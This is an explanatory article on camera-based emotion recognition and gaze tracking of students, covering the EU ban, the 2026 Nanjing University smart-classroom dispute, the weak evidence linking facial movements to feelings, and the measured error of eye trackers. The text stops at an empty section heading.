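# Emotion recognition and gaze tracking of students: accuracy, consent and the EU ban

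## How cameras and eye trackers are used to watch students

Emotion recognition is software that identifies or infers a person's emotions from the face, voice, posture or other bodily signals. Gaze tracking estimates where a person is looking, using either a dedicated eye tracker or ordinary video. Schools, universities and researchers use both on students, mostly to estimate engagement, which is how involved a student is in a lesson through behaviour, feeling and thought. Many systems score engagement only by what a camera can detect. One such score, familiar in Chinese universities, is the heads-up rate, the share of students in a camera image whose heads are raised.

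Since February 2025, the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in education, except for medical or safety purposes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets the conditions under which organisations may process personal data, including video of identifiable students. Some of the best-documented recent cases come from Asia, where neither law ordinarily applies.

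### From recording to label

The systems have different components, but most of them follow much the same steps. They record students, find faces, extract features, assign a label and show the result to someone. One example is EngageSense, a system for online classes that Irfan, Patel and Hassan of London Metropolitan University published in 2025. According to *Camera-Based AI in UK Classrooms* (2026), a review of the British evidence by the education-technology vendor Constructor, EngageSense takes video from a student's laptop webcam and first searches each image for a face. The detector divides the image into small cells, counts the directions in which brightness changes within each cell, and passes the counts to a classifier that separates faces from everything else.

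Face detection draws a box around a face without identifying the person. Face recognition also converts the face into a string of numbers, called a template, and compares it with stored templates of known people. Software can count raised heads in a lecture hall with detection alone, but it needs recognition to take a roll call by camera. This difference is important in the Nanjing case below.

Next the software extracts features. It locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and uses their positions to estimate the angle of the head and the movements of facial muscles, such as those that lower the brow. In EngageSense, one neural network classifies the direction of the eyes as left, right or centre, and another estimates 19 key points on the body, which the program uses to work out posture.

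Up to this point the software has estimated physical quantities, with some error. When it assigns a label, it begins to infer the student's state of mind. Some labels come from a fixed rule, such as counting a head tilted above a certain angle as raised. Others come from a classifier trained on examples that people have labelled. Devasya and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde, for example, trained theirs on DAiSEE, a public collection of 9,068 short videos labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration. Parsonage, Horton and Read, working at Ribblesdale High School in England, had pupils produce the labels. One pupil worked on a cryptography task in front of a camera while a partner, who could not see the screen, marked each change between "engaged" and "disengaged". EngageSense combines gaze and posture over each second of video and rates the student as fully, partially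 or not engaged.

The last step is to show someone the results. In 2019, Sixth Tone described a photograph of a Chinese classroom that had spread on the microblogging site Weibo, with coloured rectangles over the pupils' faces. A pupil looking at the blackboard was labelled "Focused", and another with his head in his desk drawer was labelled "Distracted". Other systems show only a percentage for the whole room or a curve over the length of the lesson, without showing individuals. The type of display largely determines what the recipient can do with the results.

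### Four settings

A camera in a physical classroom films dozens of people at once from a distance, and students in front hide those behind. Its output may go to the teacher, who can then slow down, repeat a point or speak to one student. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2020 that Huamin Qu and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had tested a system on toddlers in Japan and university students in Hong Kong, giving the teachers a readout for each individual and one for the group.

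In Chinese universities, the output often goes directly to the people who assess teaching. In Sixth Tone's *Heads Up! Can China’s AI Classrooms Really Tell When Students Are Learning?* (2026), Lin Ping, a lecturer in Anhui province, recalled that any staff member who logged in could at first see every instructor's records, and that the system also tracked instructors' punctuality. After stern objections, the university allowed only teachers and senior administrators to see the records. Han Yanyan, a lecturer in southern China, discovered only on the first day of term that her room was full of cameras. She didn't know what the system stored or whether it would count in her annual review, so she dropped her usual jokes, kept to the textbook and found herself telling students, "Heads up, look at me." She relaxed somewhat months later, after seeing no colleague disciplined over the data.

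In online lessons, each student sits at arm's length from their own camera, so the software analyses one large face. Linson, Xu, English and Fisher built a prototype for this setting, called PUZZLED, in 2022. Ten university students watched two recorded lectures on their own devices while laptop webcams filmed them. They clicked a button whenever they felt they were struggling and later reviewed the recording to report on themselves, and independent observers marked the moments that looked like struggle. The researchers then placed the software's estimates, the clicks and the observers' notes on one timeline of the lecture. This was meant to show the instructor where the group as a whole got stuck, so that they could rewrite that passage. The prototype made no decisions about marks or sanctions.

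Remote proctoring uses similar components to supervise online exams by webcam and software. The software typically flags events such as a candidate looking away from the screen, leaving the frame or sharing it with a second person, and a human reviewer may then examine the flagged moments. The reviewer can open a misconduct case or help to annul a result, so a wrong flag can harm a student far more than being wrongly labelled bored in a lecture. Constructor noted that Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, considers AI unlikely to comply with its rules when it is the only form of remote invigilation. For exams sat in school, the body that sets the rules for British exam boards still requires people in the room, normally one invigilator for every 30 candidates in a written paper and one for every 20 in an on-screen test.

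Research with eye trackers is the most precise of the four and has the fewest consequences for the student. A typical tracker shines near-infrared light on the eye and films the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea. The participant first looks at a few known points so that the software can match that person's eye positions to places on the screen. It then estimates the gaze point, the spot where the eyes are looking, many times a second. Researchers use the method to study how people read, or which parts of a diagram they look at before answering a question. Participants normally sign a consent form, and the data stay with the research team, which has no say over anyone's grades.

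### Why teachers want it: the EmoSense project

Developers of classroom systems usually begin their case with class size. EmoSense, a platform under development at Singapore's National Institute of Education, is a recent and fairly careful example. In NTU Singapore's *Local AI Technology Makes Student Emotions Visible, Helping Teachers Refine Teaching Strategies* (2026), project leader Alwyn Lee argues that a teacher cannot accurately observe every student's emotional responses in a class of 30 to 40, and that informal impressions depend on where students sit, their personality and how expressive their faces are. Lee's team wants to give teachers a more systematic picture in real time.

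The project concentrates on epistemic emotions, which arise from learning itself, such as curiosity, confusion and boredom. Students watch a short video or review material on their own devices and report how they feel while software analyses their facial expressions. The platform combines the two sources. The teacher sees how many students in the class are experiencing excitement, enjoyment, frustration or boredom, and each student receives a personal report intended to support self-awareness. Lee said that the purpose is not to label students, but the team also expects teachers to identify those who repeatedly report anxiety or frustration, or to look into why a small group stays disengaged while most of the class is interested. For at least some purposes, then, teachers would have more than class totals.

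By June 2026, more than 50 pupils aged 10 to 15 had tried EmoSense outside their schools. The team had scheduled a pilot in a secondary-school science laboratory for July, and planned to extend the work to the university's business school later that year and to more schools in 2027. The announcement contains no accuracy figures. Much of the system relies on asking students what they feel, which a teacher could do without a camera.

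The other common reason for monitoring students is to notice confusion early. Qu told IEEE Spectrum that knowing whether a lecture is too hard, and when students get bored, can help improve teaching. Richard Tong, then chief architect at the tutoring company Squirrel AI Learning, doubted that teachers would have time to read reports on individual students and expected the technique to be more useful in automated one-to-one tutors.

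University administrators in China are concerned with the more basic problem of students skipping class or not listening. *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026), a report in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), includes the account of a philosophy lecturer under the pseudonym Liu Han. Electronic sign-in showed three students missing from one of his classes, but an inspector who called the roll found ten missing. The inspector suggested checking attendance three times per class, which would take up teaching time because his classes have 50 to 100 students. His university's AI system can report attendance and flag a student who seems to be playing a game on a phone, but a teacher still has to go and check, and the system cannot tell whether a student at a laptop is taking notes.

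### Nanjing University, November 2026

In the summer of 2026, Nanjing University, one of China's nine elite C9 universities, refitted 113 shared classrooms on its Xianlin campus as "smart classrooms" under a contract worth just over 31.52 million yuan (about 4.7 million US dollars). The tender's technical requirements included face detection, face recognition, automatic headcounts and calculation of the heads-up rate. A commentator for Time Weekly (时代周报) counted eight uses of the word "face" in the documents, including a "face feature library", and three of "heads-up rate" (*南大智慧教室不采集人脸，“以学生为本”别等花完3152万元才说*, 2026). The purchase included 115 media units with these algorithms built in, at 7,000 yuan each, or roughly 800,000 yuan in total. That is under 3% of the contract, although several other items in the tender also supported face detection or recognition.

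The dispute began when students learned from a notice that Nanjing University would use its new system to record attendance in certain teachers' courses for a full week, 王 (2026) reported in *南京大学回应"智慧教室"争议* for the Shanghai news site The Paper. A screenshot then circulated showing three camera views of a large lecture hall with empty front rows. The figures beneath them, translated in China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), were 159 students expected, 95 present, 70 late, an attendance rate of 59.75% and a heads-up rate of 92.63%.

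The heads-up rate of 92.63% equals 88 students out of 95, so the software divided by the number in the room. Of the 159 students the university expected, 55% had their heads raised. A half-empty hall can therefore produce a high heads-up rate, and might do so more easily than a full one if the least interested students stay away. It is unclear how the 70 late arrivals were counted. Their number does not match the 64 absentees, and if they were among the 95 present, nearly three in four of the audience came late.

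王 said a teacher had written in a class chat group that the attendance data would directly affect students' coursework marks and might even stop their exam from counting. Students told reporters that nobody had asked for their consent and that they feared the university and its technology suppliers might hold their facial data. They also said the counting of raised heads made them uncomfortable, even without face recognition.

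On 4 November two offices of the university replied (南京大学, 2026). They said the refit was meant to improve sound and video, stream lectures between campuses and let students replay them, and that the purchase had gone through expert review and public tender. They described mid-term teaching checks as routine and said the university planned to try counting attendance through the system this term to get objective data for improving courses. They denied online reports that a higher authority had ordered the check and that attendance would count towards grades. They also said that, without authorisation, the system does not collect facial or other biometric information in teaching or perform face recognition, and that it no longer counts the heads-up rate, "considering that ways of learning in class are more diverse". They said the leaked picture was somebody's personal screenshot from online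 supervision at the Suzhou campus in May.

The two accounts contradict each other less than they first seem to. The university's denial settles whether it had a policy of lowering marks, but a teacher may well have threatened students with lower marks anyway. The tender lists what the equipment must be able to do, whereas the university was describing what it does with the equipment, and the phrase "without authorisation" does not specify who would have to authorise a change. If the screenshot does come from Suzhou in May, its figures cannot have come from the 113 refitted rooms on the Xianlin campus, where installation finished only in the summer. But it would show that a system at another campus of the same university was counting raised heads months before the public heard of it.

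Commentators criticized these gaps. In *南大启用智慧教室引争议，使用边界到底在哪里* (2026), a writer for 极目新闻 (Jimu News) asked whether "no longer" meant that the system had been counting all along, and thought the university should have announced beforehand what data it would collect and where it would store them. 时代周报 argued that either the university had paid for functions it did not need, or it had stopped using them only temporarily and no document settled who could switch them back on. Writing for the Beijing News, 马 (2026) argued in *公众为何对"大学抬头率"这么敏感* that a purchase can follow every procurement rule and still be made without asking teachers and students. The blogger Ye Kefei, whom China Digital Times translated, expected students to perform for the algorithm and doubted that a raised head shows attention.

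*大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控* (2026), a comment from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), called it a decent idea to measure a class as a whole to improve teaching, and accepted cameras for attendance where the law allows them. It objected to scoring individual students and tying the score to their marks.

### How common the systems are

Other universities had already used such systems before Nanjing University did. Yicai's commentator listed Jiangnan University, Heilongjiang University, Wenzhou University and Northeast Forestry University as users of similar "AI class patrols", and 中国新闻周刊 added Shenyang Institute of Technology and Ningxia Institute of Technology. Administrators speak of the "three rates", meaning attendance, raised heads and occupied front rows, or of four when they include classroom interaction. One university, which Yicai did not name, advertised that attendance had risen by 16%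 and student attention by 14% after it introduced its system. The attention figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the university measured attention and what it compared the result with. These lists show that the practice is familiar, but without a national count they don't show what share of China's universities has adopted it.

Human inspectors monitored classes before AI systems did. 中国新闻周刊 gave the example of Wuhan University's School of Urban Design, where attendance and the heads-up rate together make up 30% of a course's overall teaching-quality rating, apart from high-level teaching awards. Universities use the automated figures in different ways. Some tie them directly to students' grades and teachers' performance reviews, according to *创新谈丨建智慧教室要把“智慧”用对地方* (毛, 2026), a comment in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Students at Jiangnan and at Southern Medical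 University told Sixth Tone that staff had spoken of including the rates in teachers' evaluations. But at an elite university in Shaanxi, an associate professor who oversees undergraduate teaching in one school said that cameras had covered all its multimedia classrooms for years and that the data did not affect pay, promotion or grades.

There was a similar controversy in 2019, when China Pharmaceutical University, also in Nanjing, fitted two classrooms with face recognition for attendance. The director of its library and information centre told The Paper that the system could also record how often students raised their heads and whether they were on their phones or asleep, the South China Morning Post reported. Within days, an education ministry official called for limits on the technology. Zeng Liaoyuan, an engineer at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, said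 at the time that very few Chinese universities could do any meaningful analysis with AI and that most classroom cameras checked attendance and the general situation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence is watching China's students*. The 2026 tender suggests that these functions have since become standard, at 7,000 yuan a unit.

There is less evidence from outside China. Constructor, a vendor with an interest in how the British market develops, found no publicly verified school or university in the United Kingdom that routinely uses AI cameras to score engagement or to replace human invigilators in exam rooms. It did find research, such as the Strathclyde and Ribblesdale projects, and two cases of face recognition for paying in school canteens, both of which involved the data protection regulator. Its paper ends by outlining a UK pilot it thinks viable. A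 company in that position would seem to have more reason to overstate adoption than to deny it, which lends the negative finding some credibility, but a search of public documents would miss a school that bought a system without disclosing it. Remote proctoring spread across many countries when universities moved their exams online during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a proctored exam is probably where many students outside Asia are most likely to encounter eye-tracking software.

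## What facial expressions show about emotion

Software can count raised heads just by estimating an angle, but to label a student bored or anxious, it has to infer feelings from facial movements. Psychologists still dispute that inference, but developers have often taken it for granted, as Tcherkassof and Dupré point out in *The emotion–facial expression link* (2020).

An emotion is a fairly short episode that is usually about something, such as anger at an unfair mark. It combines a feeling, a judgement of the situation and changes in the body. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything, so a pupil can be gloomy all week for no reason. Llurba and Palau (2024), in *Real-Time Emotion Recognition for Improving Teaching-Learning Process*, a review of 22 studies of face-to-face lessons, note that emotions, moods and stress are closely related but not interchangeable. Footage of a pupil's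 downturned mouth at one moment does not show whether the pupil is sad about something, has been low for days, or has a mouth of that shape.

Most people use "facial expression" to mean a movement of the face that shows an emotion, but that link needs testing. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) therefore prefer neutral wording such as "pattern of facial movements", and would not call a smile an expression of happiness without evidence that the person is happy. Their review concentrates on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, the six emotions that researchers have studied most.

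### The inference from face to feeling

Suppose a program reports that a student is angry because her brow is lowered. The report is justified only if all of the following premises hold:

- The software has read the movement correctly.
- People who are angry regularly lower their brows (reliability).
- People who are not angry seldom lower their brows (specificity).
- Both patterns hold across people, cultures and situations, including this student in this classroom (generalisability).

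Barrett and colleagues also require experiments to have validity, by which they mean independent evidence that the people filmed were in the emotional state being studied. Experiments almost never provide this evidence. No measurement of the body or brain has yet consistently identified any single emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same.

In a typical experiment, researchers try to make people angry and then watch their faces, which gives an estimate of how often angry people scowl. A program that infers anger from a scowl depends instead on how often scowling people are angry, and the two figures can be far apart.

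### Reading the movement

Researchers describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which numbers each visible movement. Action unit 4 is a lowered brow and action unit 12 is a raised corner of the lips. The codes describe movements, not emotions. Human coders train for weeks, and the reliability between experts approaches 0.80 for individual units, where 1 is perfect.

According to Barrett and colleagues, software matches expert coders more than 90% of the time when people pose facing the camera, in good light, with nothing covering the face. Accuracy is lower on everyday images. In a 2017 competition, developers trained 38 algorithms on a million images, and accuracy on a separate set of everyday images was below 83%. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops with both missed movements and false detections, was below 0.65. These results are a poor guide to the software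 of 2026, and Barrett and colleagues expected steady improvement. Better cameras and more training data can improve the detection of facial movements, but a program could detect every movement correctly and still be wrong about the feeling.

### How often the face follows the feeling

On reliability, Barrett and colleagues rely mainly on a 2018 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, which covered 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the predicted face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, with figures for single emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. The correlation between the strength of an emotion and the strength of the matching expression averaged 0.31. Barrett and colleagues classify rates of 20% to 39% as weak evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 70% to 90% as strong, so the 22% average is near the bottom of the weak range. Durán and Fernández-Dols, who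 ran that analysis, later looked only at studies that had coded the complete predicted face with FACS. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021) reports an average co-occurrence of 0.13 in this stricter test.

In two studies, researchers filmed judo fighters who had just won a match and looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lips and is reputed to be the sign of real joy. Only 8 of 55 winners produced one in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' own reports of how happy they were.

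Witkower, Rule and Tracy replied to Durán and Fernández-Dols in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), accepting their data but rejecting their conclusion. They argued that the association between emotions and the predicted facial signals is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported across personality and social psychology.

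Both sides can be right about the same numbers because they use them to answer different questions. A correlation of 0.31 is respectable evidence that feelings and facial expressions are linked. It also means that differences in the strength of the emotion account for only about a tenth of the differences in expression, which leaves a lot of room for error in judging one person at one moment. More recent literature has reached a similar position. *Faking It Isn’t Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) describes general agreement that certain expressions accompany certain emotions more often than chance, but adds that the relationship is weak and variable.

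Amusement matches its expression more closely than the average suggests. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), a review of laboratory experiments, reports high coherence between amusement and smiling, but people who were surprised or disgusted showed the traditional face only in a minority of cases. Software that detected whether students were amused by a lecturer's jokes would therefore have stronger evidence behind it than software that looked for disgust.

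### A frown with several causes

Evidence on specificity is thinner because most published studies do not report how often a face appears when the emotion is absent. Barrett and colleagues could therefore give no overall figure, and they list the specificity of adults' spontaneous expressions as unknown. They do describe some failures of specificity. In one experiment, researchers held the arms of one-year-olds to make them angry. The predicted anger face appeared in 24% of the infants, and the face that theorists assign to surprise appeared in 54%. Adults can also produce the Duchenne smile when they are not happy. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, a comment on the claim that this smile reliably signals positive emotion, found no single study showing that it signals only positive emotion.

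A student who lowers her brow and narrows her eyes at the board may be angry with the teacher, concentrating, or in need of glasses. Theorists have included the lowered brow in their proposed faces for anger, fear, sadness, pain and confusion. The one for confusion combines a lowered brow, narrowed eyelids and a tilted head, all of which a short-sighted student could easily produce while trying to read small writing. The image alone does not show which explanation is right. A teacher would notice that she had copied a word wrongly, or would ask her.

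When an emotion is uncommon, the reliability of a label such as "angry" depends mainly on specificity, or how rarely the student makes the same expression for other reasons. Researchers have seldom measured this. If a student is angry in 20 of 1,000 moments of lesson time and scowls in about 35% of them, the rate given in Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, an essay setting out Barrett's case, she scowls 7 times in anger. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 980 moments, that adds 49 scowls, so only 7 of her 56 scowls, or one in eight, come from anger. If she scowled in 90% of her angry moments, the share would rise to about a quarter. If she still scowled in 35% of them but in only 1% of the other moments, it would rise to about four in ten. Only the 35% comes from research, and the other figures are invented.

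Some psychologists hold appraisal theories, in which single facial movements reflect single judgements about a situation and observers combine these into an emotion. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) tests these theories. On this view, a lowered brow might mean that something is difficult or in the way, rather than anger itself. A student could lower their brow for that reason when angry, concentrating or short-sighted. A camera might then detect difficulty quite well, and the mistake would be to label it an emotion.

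### Other people and other places

Schools would use these systems on children, whose expressions do not seem to follow the predicted patterns any better than adults' do. Barrett and colleagues describe a study in which researchers filmed families at home over four days. In situations the researchers classed as angry, such as quarrels between siblings, children raised their voices 42% of the time, whined about 21% of the time and scowled 16% of the time. Children also learn early to hide what they feel. In an experiment, preschoolers who unwrapped a disappointing present, such as broken sunglasses, smiled and thanked the adult who gave it to them.

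Facial expressions and how people interpret them also vary by culture. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotions in a small, remote society. Most research in such societies examines how people interpret photographs, and the results conflict. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for instance, saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers call fear. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* (2019), Japanese participants could copy photographs of the standard faces, but when they responded to scenarios, only their happy and surprised faces clearly matched the theory.

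Defenders of the idea that people share common facial expressions have responded with much larger samples. Cowen and colleagues applied machine learning to more than six million internet videos and concluded that sixteen types of facial expression occur in similar social contexts around the world (abstract reprinted in Bownds, 2020). One objection, raised in the essay on Pocket, is that human raters trained the software by labelling the faces, so it learned how people interpret a movement. The social context also doesn't establish what someone feels, since many people smile at parties they would rather leave.

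That objection applies less to *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), because its participants reported their own feelings. The researchers showed 2,185 evocative videos to people who lived mainly in Japan, Europe and North America, and recorded 45,231 facial reactions. They found 21 dimensions of emotion in the reports, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them, despite what the paper calls "massive individual differences". This is good evidence that faces carry more information than six stock expressions can capture, but it is weaker support for classroom systems. The researchers chose clips to provoke reactions, which few lectures do reliably, and a pattern can hold across thousands of viewers without being dependable for any one of them.

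The two camps have also moved closer on method. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend the theory that basic emotions have their own signals, conceded in Emotion Researcher's *Debate* that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and pointed to signals in the voice, gaze, head and body. Barrett and colleagues think researchers might be able to diagnose emotions by combining many measurements of the same person over many situations. A webcam that scores only a student's face, with no record of how that student usually looks, leaves out both the other signals and the repeated measurements.

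### The emotions of learning

Boredom, confusion, frustration and interest usually matter more in lessons than emotions like disgust, but research on facial expressions has the least to offer about these states. Barrett and colleagues cite a literature search that returned over 700 entries on facial expression for the six standard emotions, but fewer than 70 for interest, love, shame, contempt, hate, distress and guilt combined.

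Theorists have proposed facial expressions for some of the learning emotions. In one set that Barrett and colleagues reproduce, a bored person has drooping eyelids and a tilted head, perhaps resting on a hand, and an interested person has raised eyebrows and a slight smile. The set does not include frustration. Tired students also have drooping eyelids. Raised eyebrows are also part of the proposed expression for surprise, and in some cultures they are a greeting. Barrett and colleagues conclude that too few researchers have recorded people's spontaneous expressions in these states to judge either reliability or specificity.

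Some emotions may have no facial expression to detect. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that whether an emotion comes with an expression depends on the benefits and harms of showing it to others over evolutionary history. It lists jealousy, envy and regret among the emotions that seem to lack a distinctive facial expression. The argument is about evolution, but the same trade-off exists in a classroom, where a bored student has an obvious reason to hide their boredom from the person who marks their work.

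Some developers have used the standard emotions anyway. Salloum, Alomari and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion recognition for enhanced learning*, set out to detect "students' emotions" and trained their software on FER2013, a public collection of 35,887 small greyscale images of faces. Its seven labels are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The software therefore cannot label a student as confused, however well it sorts the images.

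Emotion labels have to be translated into something useful for teaching. Llurba and Palau describe a proposal in which a screen shows the teacher that a high percentage of the class is sad. The teacher concludes that these students are not listening, and repeats the point or asks a question. This requires two inferences, from the face to sadness and from sadness to inattention. The second is no more reliable than the first, because a sad student may be listening closely and a cheerful one may be chatting to a neighbour.

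Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing real-time facial emotion recognition in classrooms via Attention-ResNet optimization*, addressed the shortage of suitable data by building a collection of faces from real classrooms and developing a standard procedure for labelling them. This removes the mismatch between internet pictures and students at their desks, but someone labelling an image can still only judge what the face appears to show.

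### Where the reference labels come from

Developers train and test the software on reference labels, the answers they count as correct. The labels usually come from actors' poses, observers' judgments or the students' own reports. Dawel and colleagues argue that researchers have long confused what faces people make when they feel something, how accurately others judge that feeling, and how others interpret a face regardless of what the person feels. Labels that are excellent for studying one of these can be useless for studying another.

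Researchers know which emotion an actor's pose is meant to show, but a person who wrinkles their nose on instruction need not be disgusted. Dawel and colleagues report that two-thirds of the studies of face perception in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used pictures from four mostly posed sources, and that viewers do not take many of these pictures for genuine emotion. Some patients with brain damage can smile on request but not at a pleasant event, and others the reverse, because posed and spontaneous expressions depend on partly separate nerve pathways. So tests on posed expressions can show that software recognises a deliberate signal, but not that it recognises a feeling. Actors also differ in how they portray the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) reports that when professional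 actors portrayed 13 categories of emotion in response to detailed scenarios, only their expressions of fear, happiness and surprise showed moderate reliability and specificity.

Observers' labels show how a face looks to other people, which is useful because teachers also respond to appearances. Agreement between observers does not show that their labels are accurate, and it depends heavily on how the researcher asks. When people match a posed face from their own culture to a word on a short list, about 72% to 93% choose the expected emotion, according to the studies that Barrett and colleagues summarise. When they choose their own words, agreement is only moderate for posed faces and weak for spontaneous ones. The pupils at Ribblesdale High School who marked their partners as engaged or disengaged were also observers, so a classifier trained on their marks predicts whether a pupil looks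 engaged to a classmate.

Students' own reports are the only labels that come from someone with access to the feeling, but they can be unreliable. People can have an emotion without noticing it or lack the words for it, and a student may not want to admit to boredom. Asking during the lesson interrupts the feeling, while asking afterwards relies on memory. But without a bodily measure that could correct these reports, developers who want to claim that their software detects feelings have little else to test it against.

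Labels from different sources can also conflict. For example, a student and two trained judges might watch a recording of her in a lesson and label each moment as bored, confused or interested. Because the judges have learned the same rules and see the same face, they might agree with each other far more often than either agrees with her. Software trained on the judges' labels could then match them closely and still contradict most of the student's own.

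## What gaze shows about attention

Researchers can check a gaze estimate more directly than an emotion label. They ask someone to look at a dot and measure how far the software's estimated gaze point is from it. They have no comparable reference for anger or boredom. Schools usually want gaze data to tell them whether a student is paying attention, and that inference, like an emotion label, can only be checked against what the student reports or what an observer thinks.

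### Three ways to measure gaze

An infrared eye tracker films the pupil and the bright spot that its lamp makes on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. In the camera image, the pupil moves more than the spot when the eye turns, but the two move together when the head shifts slightly. The pupil's position relative to the spot therefore depends mainly on how far the eye has turned, and the software uses it to calculate the gaze point.

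The conversion differs from person to person because eyes differ in shape, so a session starts with calibration on a few known points, often nine. The participant then looks at a set of points again, which shows how much error remains. Researchers measure this error as the angle at the eye between the line to the target and the line to the estimated gaze point. They call the angle "accuracy", although a lower number means a more accurate tracker. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, prefer "inaccuracy" for that reason.

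*Eye tracker calibration* lists makers' stated errors of 0.3° to 0.75° for 15 trackers of this kind, but warns that a laboratory may not match them. Niehorster and colleagues put the error of the video-based trackers in their own laboratory at about 0.5°. Trackers built into glasses had larger errors, from 1.73° to 3.37°, in a study of pairs working together. The partners sat about 1.5 metres apart, so a person's eyes and mouth were less than 3° apart in their partner's view. The researchers couldn't tell which a participant was looking at, so they counted any look at the face as eye contact.

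Pupils also change size, and a tracker can record this as eye movement. In *The effect of pupil size on data quality in head-mounted eye trackers*, Salari, Niehorster and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to stare at a fixed target while the screen behind it switched between white and black. Four head-mounted trackers recorded false gaze shifts of 0.94° to 3.46°. Mental effort and emotion also change pupil size, so a student who is thinking hard may seem to move her eyes slightly, though probably by less than in this experiment, which used strong changes of light.

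Appearance-based estimation needs only ordinary video. A neural network trained on many pictures of people looking in known directions estimates gaze direction from a new picture of the eyes, face or head. Webcam eye trackers usually add a calibration for each user. In *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) tested one called Chiasm on 505 people at home. Just after calibration, the average error was 2.39 cm on the screen, or about 2.3° at a viewing distance of 60 cm. It rose to 3.18 cm on a second set of dots that did not pulse, and to 3.77 cm after a three-minute game that encouraged people to move their heads. For the 42 people who wore glasses, it reached 4.95 cm. The error of WebGazer, a free tracker that many researchers use, rose from 4.51 cm to 6.18 cm in a separate group of 101 people. Belopolsky and Perdreau co-founded the company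 that makes Chiasm, but they kept people who had failed the calibration in the sample, which made Chiasm's figures worse.

Software that analyses a classroom usually has no calibration. *FlexGaze* (Li and Soleymani, 2026) used eight public image collections to test a model that estimates gaze from a picture of the head alone. Its average error was 3.5° for people using phones and tablets and about 11° in two collections of more varied indoor and outdoor scenes. When the software could not find a face, for instance because the person had turned away, the error was 16° in one of those two collections and 20° in the other.

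The error for phones and tablets is low partly because someone holding a device can only look in a narrow range of directions. A program that always guessed the average direction would be wrong by just 7.8°. In the indoor and outdoor scenes of the Gaze360 collection, the same method would be wrong by 51°, so the model's error of 11° there is a greater achievement. The model had also trained on other pictures from each collection. When Li and Soleymani left Gaze360 out of the training, the error on it rose from 10.9° to 17.7°, and a school's own classroom would also be new to the model.

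The error also varies between groups of people. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) compared five models on Gaze360 and reported that all five had their largest errors on people labelled African American and their smallest on people labelled Caucasian. The gap was 0.7° to 1.4°, on errors of 10° to 12°.

The cheapest method measures the angle of the head rather than the eyes, because the head is easier to see from across a room. *ReVA-HPE* (2026) reports an average error of 2.5° on BIWI, a standard test collection, and 3.8° on a second one. Another method in the comparison was off by 35° in pitch, the up-and-down angle that determines whether a head counts as raised. BIWI contains only 20 people, filmed indoors under controlled conditions. *STAG-Net* (2026) notes that a program relying on facial landmarks cannot process a frame in which it finds none,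 so its error covers only the frames where it found them. The same paper found that 36 of the 2,000 pictures in another popular test collection had physically impossible recorded head angles, some of several hundred degrees.

### How far off a few degrees is

The gaze estimate misses the true spot by the distance from the eye to the target multiplied by the tangent of the angular error. An error of 4°, whose tangent is about 0.07, puts the estimate about 4 cm off on a screen 60 cm away and about 35 cm off on a whiteboard 5 metres away. The student's distance from the camera also matters, because a student at the back of the room fills only a few pixels, which tends to increase the angular error.

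| Method | Average error | On a screen at 60 cm | On a wall at 5 m | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory infrared tracker | about 0.5° | 0.5 cm | 4 cm | Niehorster and colleagues |
| Eye-tracking glasses | 1.7–3.4° | 2–4 cm | 15–29 cm | Niehorster and colleagues |
| Calibrated webcam at home | 2.3–3.6° | 2.4–3.8 cm | – | Belopolsky and Perdreau |
| Ordinary video, phone or tablet | 3.5° | 3.6 cm | – | Li and Soleymani |
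| Ordinary video, varied scenes, face visible | 11° | – | 1 m | Li and Soleymani |
| Ordinary video, varied scenes, no face found | 16–20° | – | 1.4–1.9 m | Li and Soleymani |

An error of 4 cm on a laptop screen covers several lines of text, so the software can usually tell whether a student is looking at the left or right half of a slide, but not which line she is reading. It may also record a candidate who is reading near the edge of an exam paper as looking off the screen. At 5 metres, software with an error of 35 cm can still distinguish a look at the whiteboard from a look at the window, but an error of a metre can move a student's estimated gaze from the teacher to the wall. These errors are averages, and many single estimates are worse. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), a review of webcam eye tracking, concludes that the method is valid for studying large areas of the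 screen or sustained looks. Webcam systems typically take 12 to 30 measurements a second, too few to follow rapid eye movements.

The table has no row for head angle because a small error in measuring head angle can still come with a large error in estimating gaze. When Li and Soleymani filtered their training data, they accepted gaze directions up to 60° to the side of the head's direction and up to 80° below it. People seldom turn their eyes that far, but a student can easily read a phone on her lap while facing the board.

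### Head, eyes, attention and learning

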